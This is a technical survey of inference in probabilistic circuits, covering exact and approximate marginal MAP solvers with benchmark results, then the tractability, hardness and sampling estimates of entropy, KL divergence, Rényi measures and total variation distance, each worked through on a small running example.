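Choi and colleagues' 2022 work on marginal MAP starts from a tighter bound that Jinbo Huang, Mark Chavira and Adnan Darwiche published in 2006. The bound is computed with the one-pass method for marginal MAP, except that every sum unit without marginal determinism adds its inputs. It never exceeds the total that marginal checking uses, and for the 100 fair coins it is exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

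Choi and colleagues extend this to an upper bound for each connection on the probability of any joint query value that uses it. If the bound is no higher than the probability of a query value already found, the solver deletes the connection. The deletion can lower the probabilities of other query values, but not of any value better than the one already found, so the circuit then represents a different function with the same maximum.

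The solver can tell a sum unit's connections apart only if the unit is marginally deterministic, so it also needs a way to create such units. It does this by splitting on a query variable, which replaces the circuit with a sum unit over two copies, one for each value of the variable. The distribution stays the same, but each split can double the circuit's size. Once the solver has split on every query variable, the circuit is marginally deterministic for the query and one pass gives the answer. The solver prunes before each split to limit the growth, and it stops as soon as its upper and lower bounds meet.

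In the running example, the root is not marginally deterministic for X1 and X2, so every connection starts with the bound 0.88 and the solver can't delete any of them. Splitting on X1 gives a bound of at most 0.46 for X1=0 and 0.48 for X1=1. Scoring (1,1) gives 0.48, so the bounds meet after this one split.

Choi and colleagues used the same 20 datasets but learned their circuits with Strudel, a method that produces structured-decomposable circuits. They ran their solver and the branch-and-bound solver of Mei and colleagues on ten problems per dataset, with a limit of one hour. With 30 per cent of the variables as the query, their solver finished 199 of 200 problems and branch and bound finished 124. With 50 per cent, the counts were 187 and 105. Their solver achieved these results by splitting on the variable expected to give the lowest upper bound. When it instead split on the variable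 with the most deleted connections, it finished 155 problems at 30 per cent and 146 at 50 per cent.

The table shows how many problems each solver finished when 30 per cent of the variables were the query and 40 per cent were hidden. Branch and bound had ten minutes per problem on the LearnSPN circuits. Both solvers had an hour on the Strudel circuits.

| Dataset | Variables | LearnSPN circuit, branch and bound (of 1,000) | Strudel circuit, branch and bound (of 10) | Strudel circuit, pruning and splitting (of 10) |
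|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 111 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Netflix | 100 | 340 | 10 | 10 |
| DNA | 180 | 160 | 4 | 10 |
| Kosarek | 190 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Book | 500 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| BBC | 1,058 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Ad | 1,556 | 980 | 0 | 10 |

The two circuits learned from a dataset can differ greatly in difficulty. On Kosarek, branch and bound finished none of 1,000 problems on the LearnSPN circuit, but took 1.6 seconds on average on the Strudel circuit. On Ad, the Strudel circuit was the harder one. The dataset alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a solver will finish.

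Branch and bound is faster than pruning and splitting on problems that take less than a second, because transforming a circuit has a fixed overhead. On harder problems, pruning and splitting is much faster, averaging 5.6 seconds on Netflix against 345 for branch and bound. It still failed on some large queries, finishing only three of ten problems on BBC when the query included half of the variables. If a user stops it early, the true maximum still lies between its current bounds.

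### Good answers without a proof

Finding the best state is often much easier than proving it best. In tests by Mei and colleagues on Reuters-52, a dataset with 889 variables, max-product took about five milliseconds per problem, and no other solver found a more probable state on any of the 1,000 problems. Branch and bound ran for the full ten minutes on every problem without finishing. It never finished on eight datasets, but on seven of them, its best state when time ran out tied for the highest probability in more than 99 per cent of problems. A tie among the tested solvers doesn't prove that the state is the mode.

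Max-product did much worse on other circuits. On Netflix it reached the highest probability in only 425 of 1,000 problems. Mei and colleagues propose a simple extension, K-best tree, that finds the K most probable routes through the circuit instead of one, then scores the state at the end of each route with a full upward pass. In the running example, K=2 is enough, because the two best routes lead to (0,0) and (1,1). With K=100, the method reached the highest probability in 802 of the Netflix problems and took about a second per problem. Argmax-product, which scores the candidates at every sum unit, reached it in 906. But its running time is quadratic, which makes it slow on large circuits. It had not finished after 50 minutes on the circuit with 2.6 million connections.

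Conaty and colleagues compared argmax-product with max-product by dividing the probability of argmax-product's answer by that of max-product's. On circuits that encode the independent set problem, they tested 100 random graphs in each of 20 settings, and the average ratio per setting ranged from 1.04 to 3.96. On circuits learned from ten datasets in the public UCI repository, the ratio without evidence ranged from 1.00 to 1.62, and eight of the ten values lay between 1.07 and 1.36. The highest of the ten came from a circuit with nine variables and two sum units. A circuit of height 114 had a ratio of only 1.09, so height alone doesn't determine how much argmax-product gains.

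Conaty and colleagues suggest that a problem may be easy to approximate when the two algorithms give similar answers. Their densest graphs are evidence against this. These graphs, which gave the ratio of 1.04, have 80 vertices and 60 per cent of all possible edges. Such a random graph usually has an independent set of about seven vertices, so the mode is about seven times as probable as a state that encodes a single vertex. On these graphs, the candidates of both algorithms almost always encode a single vertex, so their answers agree but are probably far from the mode.

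A neural network can also learn to propose answers. *Neural Network Approximators for Marginal MAP in Probabilistic Circuits* (Arya, Rahman and Gogate, 2024) trains a network that takes the evidence values and outputs a number q between 0 and 1 for each binary query variable. The method scores these outputs by feeding them into the circuit, with q in place of the input for the value 1 and 1 − q in place of the input for 0. The circuit then outputs the average probability of a joint query value drawn by independently setting each variable to 1 with its probability q. Training adjusts the network to raise this average. The training examples are evidence values sampled from the circuit, so training requires no solved marginal MAP problems.

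In the running example, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25, while outputs of 1 and 1, the mode, score 0.48. The score is linear in each output separately, so no fractional output can score higher than the mode. Gradient steps can still miss the mode. If both outputs start below 0.44, each step lowers them until they settle at (0,0), which has probability 0.40.

Once trained, the network answers in linear time, and Arya and colleagues report that its answers are better than those of three other linear-time methods, including max-product. The network works for only one choice of query and observed variables, so a different choice requires new training. It gives no bound on how far its answer is from the best one.

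In 2024 the same three researchers also published ITSELF, a neural solver for MAP without hidden variables. Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference*, compared it with six other methods on 20 datasets. With 20 per cent of the variables as the query and the rest observed, ITSELF had the best average rank on one dataset. With 50 per cent, it had the best rank on none and came about fifth of seven on average.

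### Sampling with a stated confidence

Shorvon and colleagues mainly propose a sampling method that can give a guarantee with its answer. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ, and the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned state is at least 1 − ε times as probable as the mode.

The number of samples follows from a short calculation. If the mode has probability p\*, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − p\*, and m independent draws all miss it with probability

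$$(1-p^*)^m\le e^{-mp^*}.$$

The right side is at most δ when m ≥ ln(1/δ)/p\*. For 99 per cent confidence (δ = 0.01), that is ten draws in the running example and 4.6 million for a mode with probability one in a million.

Since p\* is unknown, the stopping rule uses p̂, the probability of the best state drawn so far, which one upward pass computes exactly. The method stops after (1 − ε)·ln(1/δ)/p̂ draws. If the returned state breaks the guarantee, then p̂ is below (1 − ε)p\*, so the method has made more than ln(1/δ)/p\* draws without seeing the mode, which happens with probability at most δ. With ε = δ = 0.01 and a best state of probability 0.01, the method stops after 456 draws.

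A second, deterministic rule stops sampling once the best state drawn so far is at least as probable as all undrawn states together, because that state must then be the mode.

Shorvon and colleagues claim to prove that no method based only on independent draws can stop earlier and keep the guarantee. This is slightly too strong, because their proof treats the exponential bound on the probability of a miss as exact. In the running example, eight draws already give 99 per cent confidence of seeing the mode. The difference is negligible when the mode's probability is small.

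Sampling can find a mode long before it can certify it. If all 2ⁿ states are equally probable, the first draw is a mode, but the stopping rule requires about 2ⁿ·ln(1/δ) draws to certify it. The number of draws stays polynomial only if the mode's probability p\* shrinks at most polynomially with the number of query variables.

The hardness constructions break this condition. In the circuit that encodes a logical formula with n variables, a satisfying assignment has probability 2^(3−n)/7. This is only 8/7 of the average state's probability, so sampling draws the assignment about 14 per cent more often than random guessing does. With 100 variables, a 99 per cent chance of drawing a unique satisfying assignment requires about 5 × 10³⁰ draws, or about 160 trillion years at a billion draws per second. A nearly optimal state is easy to find, because a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of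 the clauses on average and so typically has about seven eighths of the highest possible probability. But certifying by sampling that this state is within 20 per cent of the mode would again take about 10³⁰ draws.

When the required number of draws is too large, the user can fix a budget of M draws and report what they support. For each ε, the failure probability is

$$\delta=\left(1-\frac{\hat p}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{M}.$$

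On a dataset of audio preferences, the budget supported ε = 0.01 with a failure probability of δ = 0.011. On the harder MSWeb data, δ was 0.34 even at ε = 0.25, which is a very weak guarantee.

A variant of the method also scores states that differ from a promising state in one variable. Its faster stopping rule assumes that changing one variable of the mode lowers the probability by at most a fixed factor. Samples can't confirm this assumption unless they already include the mode.

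Shorvon and colleagues ran ten random problems per dataset and setting, with ε = δ = 0.01 and at most 2.5 million samples. The table shows how many of the 20 datasets each method had the best average rank on. Ties count for every tied method.

| Query / observed / hidden (%) | Max-product | Argmax-product | ITSELF | Sampling | Sampling with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 / 0 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
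| 50 / 50 / 0 | 3 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 / 50 / 30 | 1 | 14 | not run | 14 | 19 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0 | 14 | not run | 9 | 11 |

Sampling does well on small queries, but argmax-product does better on large ones. When the sampling method started from argmax-product's answer, it found a more probable state in 40 per cent of trials. In the other trials, it could still give a guarantee for that answer, though often a weak one on large queries.

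### Test problems and audit questions

These experiments draw their problems at random, but an examiner chooses the question. The amount of evidence alone can change the difficulty. Mei and colleagues kept the query at 30 per cent of the variables and varied how many of the others they observed. On EachMovie, a circuit over 500 variables, max-product tied for the best answer on all 1,000 problems when 70 per cent of the variables were observed, on 997 when 30 per cent were, and on only 540 when 10 per cent were. An examiner who asks for a model's most probable behaviour overall, with little or no evidence, may therefore get worse answers from a fast method than the benchmark averages suggest.

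Reducing the evidence affected exact solvers differently on different circuits. When the share of observed variables fell from 70 to 10 per cent, the number of problems that branch and bound finished rose from 68 to 909 on the Audio circuit but fell from 646 to 277 on DNA.

The range of circuits is also narrow. Mei, Choi and their colleagues learned their circuits from the same 20 datasets, the largest of which has 1,556 variables. Shorvon and colleagues used 15 of these and five others, none with more than 500 variables. Neither test of the exact solvers included the artificial circuits from the hardness proofs. Conaty and colleagues used such circuits but ran only the two fast algorithms on them. Shorvon and colleagues left exact solvers out of their comparison, so their rankings show which method found the more probable state but not how often that state was the mode.

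## Entropy, Kullback–Leibler divergence and related measures

MAP and related queries search for one extreme state or condition. An examiner may instead want a number that describes the whole distribution, such as how much a model's behaviour changed when its developer adjusted the weights. The standard measures come from information theory and average a logarithm over all states. The table defines four of them using natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

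| Measure | Question it answers | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy of p | How uncertain is the model? | −Σ p(x) ln p(x) |
| Cross entropy of p and q | How badly does q predict states drawn from p? | −Σ p(x) ln q(x) |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p | How far is one model from the other? | Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) |
| Mutual information of two groups of variables, U and V | How much do the groups depend on each other? | Σ p(u,v) ln(p(u,v)/(p(u)p(v))) |

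The running example has an entropy of 1.056 nats, compared with ln 4, or 1.386, for four equally probable states. The mutual information of X1 and X2 is 0.323 nats. It would be 0.690, the entropy of either variable alone, if each fully determined the other.

Suppose a developer changes the weights of A, B and C from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Call the original distribution p and the new one q.

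| State (X1, X2) | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (1,1) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| (1,0) | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| (0,1) | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The KL divergence is the cross entropy minus the entropy of p, here 1.0635 − 1.0564 = 0.0071 nats. Each state drawn from p adds that much evidence for p over q on average, so it takes about 650 draws to favour p by a factor of 100. The divergence isn't symmetric, and swapping p and q gives 0.0068 nats.

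### A query as a chain of operations

With four states, one can read these values off a table. On a large circuit, the sum has too many terms, and the logarithm prevents a simple upward pass. Before 2021, researchers had separate algorithms for particular models. Liang and Van den Broeck, for instance, had published one in 2017 for the KL divergence of probabilistic sentential decision diagrams. Vergari and colleagues replace such case-by-case work with a general method. They write a query as a chain of operations, each of which turns circuits into another circuit, and end with a sum over all states. For the KL divergence, the chain has four steps:

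1. the quotient r = p/q;
2. the logarithm s = ln r;
3. the product t = p·s;
4. the sum of t over all states.

If t is a smooth and decomposable circuit of manageable size, one upward pass performs the last step. The question is what properties p and q need for every step to produce such a circuit.

An operation is easy on a circuit if one can push it down through product units and sum units to the inputs. Vergari and colleagues show that only linear functions, powers, logarithms and exponentials turn a sum or a product into a sum or product of separate terms. A logarithm splits at a product unit because ln(f·g) = ln f + ln g. The two terms depend on different variables, so the method makes the new sum unit smooth by multiplying each term by a function that is 1 where the other factor is positive and 0 elsewhere.

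At a sum unit, the logarithm generally does not split. In the running example, B and C each contribute 0.24 to the probability of (1,1). The logarithm of the total is ln 0.48 = −0.73, whereas the two separate logarithms add up to −2.85. No rule that looks at each input alone can recover the right value, because it depends on how much the inputs overlap at that state. If the sum unit is deterministic, only one input is non-zero, and the logarithm of the sum is the logarithm of that input's weighted value:

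$$\ln\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)=\sum_{k:\,p_k(x)>0}\big(\ln w_k+\ln p_k(x)\big).$$

The right side has at most one term. The method sets the logarithm to 0 wherever the circuit outputs 0, so the other inputs contribute nothing. The resulting circuit is smooth and decomposable, and its size is linear in the original circuit's size.

The chain needs a circuit for the logarithm as a function, so that it can sum over all states. Software often uses logarithms to avoid rounding very small numbers to zero, but that is easier because it takes the logarithm of one output at a time, which any circuit allows.

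Powers behave similarly. Raising every weight and input function of a deterministic circuit to a given power raises the whole circuit to that power and leaves the graph unchanged. The quotient p/q is the product of p and q⁻¹. Determinism does not help with exponentials, because the exponential of a product is neither a product nor a sum of exponentials.

### Tracing the Kullback–Leibler divergence backwards

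Working backward from the final sum gives the conditions. The sum requires t = p·s to be smooth and decomposable, and this product is decomposable if p and s are compatible. The logarithm s requires r to be deterministic, and it splits the variables the same way r does, so s is compatible with p if r is. The quotient r = p/q is deterministic and compatible with p if p and q are both deterministic and compatible with each other. Determinism and compatibility of p and q are therefore enough, and the computation takes time proportional to the product of their sizes.

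Both distributions above have deterministic circuits that first choose X1 and then X2.

| Branch | Weight in p | Weight in q | P(X2=1) in p | P(X2=1) in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1=0 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| X1=1 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.889 | 0.857 |

The quotient circuit divides the corresponding weights and input values. It outputs 1 at (0,0) and (1,1), 1.5 at (0,1) and 0.75 at (1,0). Taking logarithms, multiplying by p and summing gives 0.06 × 0.405 − 0.06 × 0.288 = 0.0071. Of this total, the difference in weights contributes 0.0008, the branch X1=0 contributes 0.0039 and the branch X1=1 contributes 0.0024.

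Entropy follows the same pattern. The entropy of a deterministic sum unit is the entropy of its weights plus the weighted average of its inputs' entropies. Here that gives 0.690 + 0.46 × 0.387 + 0.54 × 0.349 = 1.056. *Approximate Bayesian Inference via Bitstring Representations* (2025) uses this recursion for continuous variables, on circuits whose input units are uniform over an interval. The entropy of each input unit is the logarithm of its interval's length.

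Two deterministic circuits may divide the states differently, so in general the product algorithm has to try every pair of inputs at matching sum units. In the example it needs only two pairs, because both circuits divide the states by the value of X1. In *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2024) call circuits that match in this way support-compatible and show that multiplying them takes linear time. A deterministic circuit is support-compatible with itself, which explains why entropy takes linear time and does not require structured decomposability. The KL divergence between two deterministic circuits with the same graph and different positive weights therefore also takes linear time. An auditor could use this result to compare a deterministic model before and after an adjustment of its weights.

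Wang and colleagues also extend the chain method to circuits that use operations other than addition and multiplication, such as maximisation. Marginal MAP then becomes a chain that sums over some variables and maximises over others. The extension also reduces the time needed to calculate causal effects from observational data, from quadratic to linear for backdoor adjustment and from cubic to quadratic for frontdoor adjustment.

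The KL result needs checking because the algorithm of Vergari and colleagues sums only over states to which both circuits give positive probability. Suppose q's new weights were 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so that q gave (0,1) probability zero. The true divergence would be infinite, because p still gives that state positive probability. The restricted sum, however, is 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.12) = −0.042, and a true KL divergence is never negative. To detect this problem, one can replace every positive weight in the deterministic circuit for q by 1 and every input by an indicator of where it is positive. Multiplying this circuit by p and summing gives the share of p's probability on states that q allows. Here it is 0.94, so p gives the other 0.06 to states that q rules out.

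### Conditions and hardness

In the table, S and T are the sizes of the circuits for p and q. All circuits are smooth and decomposable. The last column lists the results that Vergari and colleagues prove.

| Measure | Further structure that makes it tractable | Time | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | deterministic | S | coNP-hard without determinism |
| Cross entropy | compatible, q deterministic | S·T | #P-hard without determinism, even if compatible |
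| KL divergence | compatible, both deterministic | S·T | #P-hard without determinism, even if compatible |
| Mutual information | structured-decomposable, deterministic, and marginally deterministic for each group | S | coNP-hard even if deterministic |
| Rényi entropy, order k = 2, 3, … | structured-decomposable | S^k | #P-hard without structured decomposability |
| Rényi entropy, any positive order except 1 | deterministic | S | #P-hard without determinism |
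| Rényi divergence, order k = 2, 3, … | compatible, q deterministic | S^k·T | #P-hard without determinism |
| Rényi divergence, other orders except 1 | compatible, both deterministic | S·T | #P-hard without determinism |
| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, squared loss | structured-decomposable and compatible | S² + T² + S·T | #P-hard without compatibility |

The result for entropy resolved a question that Shih and Ermon had left open in 2020, when they published a linear-time algorithm for deterministic circuits. The hardness proof for Rényi entropies whose orders aren't natural numbers covers only order −1, so it doesn't settle orders such as one half.

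*Optimal Transport for Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) observes that the known algorithms for KL, Jensen–Shannon and Rényi divergences all need determinism, and contrasts them with a distance that needs only compatibility. It credits all of these algorithms to Vergari and colleagues, but their results don't cover the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The average of two deterministic circuits is usually not deterministic, because the inputs to its top sum unit overlap, so their method fails at the logarithm even if the circuits are compatible.

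The condition for mutual information is much stricter than it appears. It requires marginal determinism for both groups, and a sum unit with this property for two separate groups gives some states zero probability, as in marginal MAP. A model that gives every state a positive probability can therefore meet the condition only if the two groups are independent, and their mutual information is then zero. The running example has a mutual information of 0.323 and no states with zero probability, so no circuit for it meets the condition. One can still compute the value from four marginals, because each group has only one variable.

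### Why the entropy of a mixture counts solutions

The proof for entropy starts from a logical formula with n variables and m clauses of three variables each. Vergari and colleagues give every clause its own copy of every variable and build two circuits over the n·m copies.

- Circuit β outputs 1 if all copies of each variable agree, and 0 otherwise. It is a product, over the variables, of sum units with two inputs, "all copies are 0" and "all copies are 1".
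- Circuit γ outputs 1 if every clause holds on its own copies, and 0 otherwise. It is a product, over the clauses, of sum units with seven inputs, one for each way to satisfy the clause.

The circuits β and γ are both deterministic and structured-decomposable, but they are not compatible because β groups the copies by variable and γ groups them by clause. Their product would be 1 exactly at the formula's satisfying assignments, so summing it over all assignments would count them. The proof instead adds the circuits, which keeps the result decomposable. The sum β + γ is 2 at each satisfying assignment and 1 or 0 everywhere else.

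States with value 0 or 1 add nothing to −Σ p ln p, while each satisfying assignment has value 2 and adds −2 ln 2. The sum is therefore zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a fast method for computing entropy could be used to decide whether any formula is unsatisfiable.

The outputs of β + γ don't add up to 1, so this total is not yet the entropy of a probability distribution. The argument survives the correction. One upward pass gives the sum N of all outputs. Dividing every output by N gives a distribution with entropy

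$$H=\ln N-\frac{2\ln 2}{N}\,k,$$

where k is the number of satisfying assignments. Since N is known, the exact entropy reveals k. Computing entropy without determinism is therefore #P-hard, which is a stronger result than the coNP-hardness that Vergari and colleagues state.

The two-clause formula "(X1 or X2) and (not X1 or X2)" is small enough to check by hand. Each occurrence of a variable gets its own copy, which gives four copies and 16 states. Copies of the same variable agree in 4 states, and both clauses hold in 3 × 3 = 9, so N = 4 + 9 = 13. The entropy of the normalised circuit is 2.352 nats, which is 0.213 below ln 13. Multiplying this gap by 13 and dividing by 2 ln 2 gives 2, the number of satisfying assignments.

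The same construction shows that computing the mutual information between one binary variable and all the others is hard, even on a deterministic circuit. Adding a binary variable Y that records whether β or γ produced the state makes the circuit deterministic, so the joint entropy is easy to compute, as is the entropy of Y. The mutual information is the entropy of Y plus the entropy of the other variables, minus the joint entropy. A fast way to compute it would therefore also give the entropy of β + γ.

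### Hard with only two components

The hardness proofs for the mode use mixtures with many components, but the KL divergence is already hard to compute for a mixture q of two fully factorised distributions. If p is the distribution of n independent fair coin flips, KL(p‖q) equals −n ln 2 minus the average of ln q(x) over all states, so the hard part is summing ln q(x).

Vergari and colleagues use this sum to count the ways of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals. Each state x represents a split, with the numbers whose variable is 1 in one group and the rest in the other. Let D(x) be the first group's total minus the second's, let M be a large constant, and let w(x) = M·(D(x) − ½). The function

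$$\log_2\frac{2+e^{-w(x)}}{1+e^{-w(x)}}$$

is then almost exactly 1 if D(x) is positive, and almost exactly 0 otherwise. Every split has a mirror image with the groups exchanged. One of the two has a positive difference unless the totals are equal, so the sum over all states is the number of pairs minus the number of equal splits. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3 there are four pairs. Only the pair with 3 on one side and 1 and 2 on the other has equal totals, so the sum is 3.

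The logarithm of the fraction is the logarithm of its numerator minus the logarithm of its denominator. The numerator and the denominator are each a constant plus an exponential that factorises over the variables, so each is a mixture with two components. Their input units have to store exponents, because the values themselves can be too large or too small to write out. The count can then be computed from two sums of ln q(x).

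The mode of such a mixture is trivial to find because one component is constant, so the mode of the other component is the mode of the mixture. Measuring how far a circuit is from a uniform distribution can therefore be #P-hard even when its most probable state is obvious.

### Measures that only need products

Some measures avoid the problem because they never take the logarithm of a circuit. The Rényi entropy of order k is

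$$\frac{1}{1-k}\,\ln\sum_x p(x)^k.$$

The Rényi entropy of order k takes the logarithm after the sum and approaches the Shannon entropy as k approaches 1. For k = 2, the sum is the probability that two independent draws coincide, which is 0.3976 for the running example, so the Rényi entropy is 0.922 nats. This is a lower bound on the Shannon entropy because Rényi entropy never rises as the order increases. Computing the order-2 entropy tractably requires only structured decomposability.

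The k-th root of the sum of k-th powers is never below the largest probability, so it gives an upper bound on the probability of the mode, and the bound tightens as k grows. In the running example, the root is 0.631 for order 2, 0.559 for order 3 and 0.487 for order 10, and the mode has probability 0.48. Higher orders take much more computation, since the tenth power of a mixture with three components has up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 products. Vergari and colleagues prove that no method can keep the time polynomial in both the circuit's size and the order unless P = NP. Their proof uses a circuit that outputs the share of a formula's clauses that a state satisfies. The sum of k-th powers is at least 1 if the formula is satisfiable, but for an unsatisfiable formula with n variables and m clauses it falls below 1 once k exceeds about 0.69·n·m. With 20 variables and 100 clauses, that is an order of about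 1,400.

Two further measures compare different circuits. The squared loss is Σ(p(x) − q(x))², which expands into Σp² + Σq² − 2Σpq. For the two versions of the running example, it is 0.3976 + 0.3984 − 2 × 0.3976 = 0.0008. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence uses the same three sums:

$$-\ln\frac{\sum_x p(x)\,q(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x p(x)^2\;\sum_x q(x)^2}}.$$

Here the value is 0.0010. Both measures are zero only when the two distributions are identical. If both circuits are structured-decomposable but not compatible with each other, Σp² and Σq² remain tractable but Σpq is #P-hard.

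The squared loss is hard to interpret on models with many variables. Suppose p and q each consist of 100 binary variables, of which 99 are fair coins, and the remaining variable is always 0 under p and always 1 under q. No state has positive probability under both distributions, but their squared loss is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ because every probability is tiny. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is infinite here because it compares the overlap Σpq, which is zero, with Σp² and Σq².

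### Bounding the divergence of overlapping mixtures

An auditor who has the original circuits for p and q, with overlapping components, might simply compare the weights. This gives

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.4}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}=0.0353,$$

five times the true divergence of 0.0071. The number is still a valid upper bound. To see why, bring back the variable Z, which records the component. One can divide the KL divergence between the two joint distributions of state and component in two ways:

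$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(\text{joint})&=\mathrm{KL}(\text{weights})+\text{average KL of states, given the component}\\&=\mathrm{KL}(\text{states})+\text{average KL of components, given the state}.\end{aligned}$$

Both models have the same components, so the last term of the first line is zero and the joint divergence is 0.0353. The last term of the second line can't be negative, so the divergence between states is at most 0.0353.

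The two numbers differ because of the state (1,1). Under p, B and C are equally likely to have produced it, while under q, B is twice as likely as C. The divergence between these two beliefs is 0.0589, and (1,1) occurs with probability 0.48, so the difference is 0.48 × 0.0589 = 0.0283. An observer who sees only states can't tell which of them produced (1,1). B and C each produce (1,1) in 80 per cent of cases and a state that identifies them in the other 20 per cent, so only a fifth of the change in weights is visible.

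The bound extends to deeper circuits that share a graph, if the weights of each sum unit add up to one. Each sum unit contributes the divergence between its two sets of weights, multiplied by the probability that sampling from p reaches that unit, and each input unit whose distribution changed contributes a similar term. The bound is the total of these terms and takes linear time to compute. If the total is small, the two models must be close, but they can also be close when it is large. For example, if B and C were identical, moving weight between them would leave the distribution unchanged, but the bound would still be 0.0353.

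If q is deterministic and compatible with p, the Rényi divergence of order 2, ln Σ p(x)²/q(x), gives a tighter upper bound on the KL divergence, even if p is not deterministic. Here it is ln 1.015 = 0.0149. The KL divergence between the marginals of p and q on any small group of variables is a lower bound, since summing out the other variables cannot increase the divergence. For X1 alone, with marginals of 0.54 under p and 0.56 under q, this lower bound is 0.0008.

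An upper bound on the KL divergence also bounds the total variation distance. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* notes that this holds for any f-divergence whose defining function f is sufficiently curved. For the KL divergence in nats, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. The true distance is 0.02, while the exact divergence of 0.0071 limits it to 0.059 and the upper bound from the weights limits it to 0.133.

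The same shortcut is less useful for entropy. Applying the recursion for deterministic circuits to the running example, whose components overlap, gives 1.389 nats. This is the joint entropy of the state and the component, so it is an upper bound on the entropy of the state, but it exceeds ln 4 ≈ 1.386, the maximum entropy of any distribution over four states.

### Estimating by sampling

Sampling can estimate the entropy of any smooth and decomposable circuit. The method draws states from the circuit, computes ln p(x) exactly for each with an upward pass, and averages −ln p(x). For n binary variables, with n at least 3, the variance of ln p(x) is at most (n ln 2)². With 100 variables, about 480,000 draws are therefore enough to guarantee a standard error of at most 0.1 nats, whatever the circuit's structure.

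This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns far smaller differences. In the circuit β + γ for a formula with 20 variables and 50 clauses, one satisfying assignment lowers the entropy by about 10⁻²⁹⁸ nats. No feasible number of draws could detect that difference, but an auditor who wants only a rough estimate of a model's uncertainty doesn't need to detect it.

The KL divergence can be estimated similarly, by averaging ln(p(x)/q(x)) over states drawn from p. This needs neither determinism nor compatibility, because the estimator evaluates the two circuits separately. For the two versions of the running example, about 30,000 draws reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value. Mutual information can be estimated the same way, with three upward passes per draw to compute p(u,v), p(u) and p(v).

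Unlike ln p(x), the ratio p(x)/q(x) has no general bound. If q gives zero probability to a state that has probability one in a million under p, the divergence is infinite, but 18,400 draws would miss that state 98 per cent of the time and the estimate would look stable and small. To rule this out, an auditor needs a lower bound on q(x), for instance from the smallest weights and input probabilities in its circuit, or an exact check of which states q allows.

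## Total variation, Wasserstein distance and exact equality

The KL divergence measures how quickly evidence accumulates for one model over another, which says little directly about behaviour. An examiner who has approved model p and now receives an adjusted version q may instead want to know how much the probability of any event could have changed. The answer is the total variation distance, a maximum over all events E, where an event is any set of states:

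$$d(p,q)=\max_{E}\,|p(E)-q(E)|=\sum_x \max\big(0,\;p(x)-q(x)\big).$$

The sum is over the states that p makes more probable than q does, and these states form an event that reaches the maximum. The distance between the running example and its reweighted version is 0.02, so the probability of any event defined on X1 and X2 differs between them by at most two percentage points.

This guarantee covers events that nobody thought of checking, although, like any additive bound, it is of little use for very rare ones.

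### Hard even for independent variables

In *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete*, Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2024) prove that computing the exact total variation distance is #P-complete even if both models treat all their binary variables as independent. Such a model is a circuit with one product unit and no sum units. It is smooth, decomposable, deterministic and marginally deterministic for every set of variables, and any two such circuits over the same variables are compatible. Therefore, no combination of the structural properties defined so far can make exact total variation tractable. The KL divergence between two such circuits is the sum of the divergences of the single variables.

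The proof relies on counting how many subsets of a list of whole numbers have a product equal to a target. For the numbers 2, 3 and 6 and the target 6, the subsets are {6} and {2,3}, so the answer is 2.

1. Each number a gets an independent variable that is 1 with probability a/(1 + a), here 2/3, 3/4 and 6/7. A state selects the numbers whose variables are 1, and its probability is their product divided by 3 × 4 × 7 = 84. The task is now to count the states with probability v = 6/84.
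2. A comparison model gives each of the eight states probability v. That adds up to only 48/84, so both models get an extra variable, which is always 1 in the original model and is 1 with probability 48/84 in the comparison model. The distance between them is the total excess over v. Three states exceed v, by 6/84, 12/84 and 30/84, so the distance is 0.571.
3. Both models get one more variable, which is 1 with probability 0.6 in the original model and 0.4 in the comparison model. This splits every state in two. A state with probability above or below v contributes as much as before, but a state with probability exactly v now contributes 0.6v − 0.4v = 0.2v. The distance rises to 0.6.

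The increase is 0.0286, which is 2 × 0.2v, so two states have probability v. In larger instances, the final variable must be much closer to a fair coin so that states with probabilities near v do not change the count. The answer then depends on a tiny difference between two distances, and the proof does not rule out good approximations.

### Estimating the distance by sampling

The distance is also an average over states drawn from p:

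$$d(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big)\Big].$$

Each draw takes one upward pass through each circuit, and its score lies between 0 and 1. About 18,400 draws are therefore enough for an additive error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, the same number as for the probability of a single event. The circuits need not be deterministic or compatible.

In the running example, only (0,1) has a non-zero score. It occurs with probability 0.06 and has a score of 1 − 0.04/0.06 = 1/3, so the average score, which equals the distance, is 0.02. The guaranteed error of 0.01 is half of this distance, but the scores vary so little that the standard error after that many draws is about 0.0006.

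Rare states distort the estimate of the total variation distance less than they distort the estimate of the KL divergence. A state that has probability one in a million under p and is impossible under q adds only one millionth to the distance.

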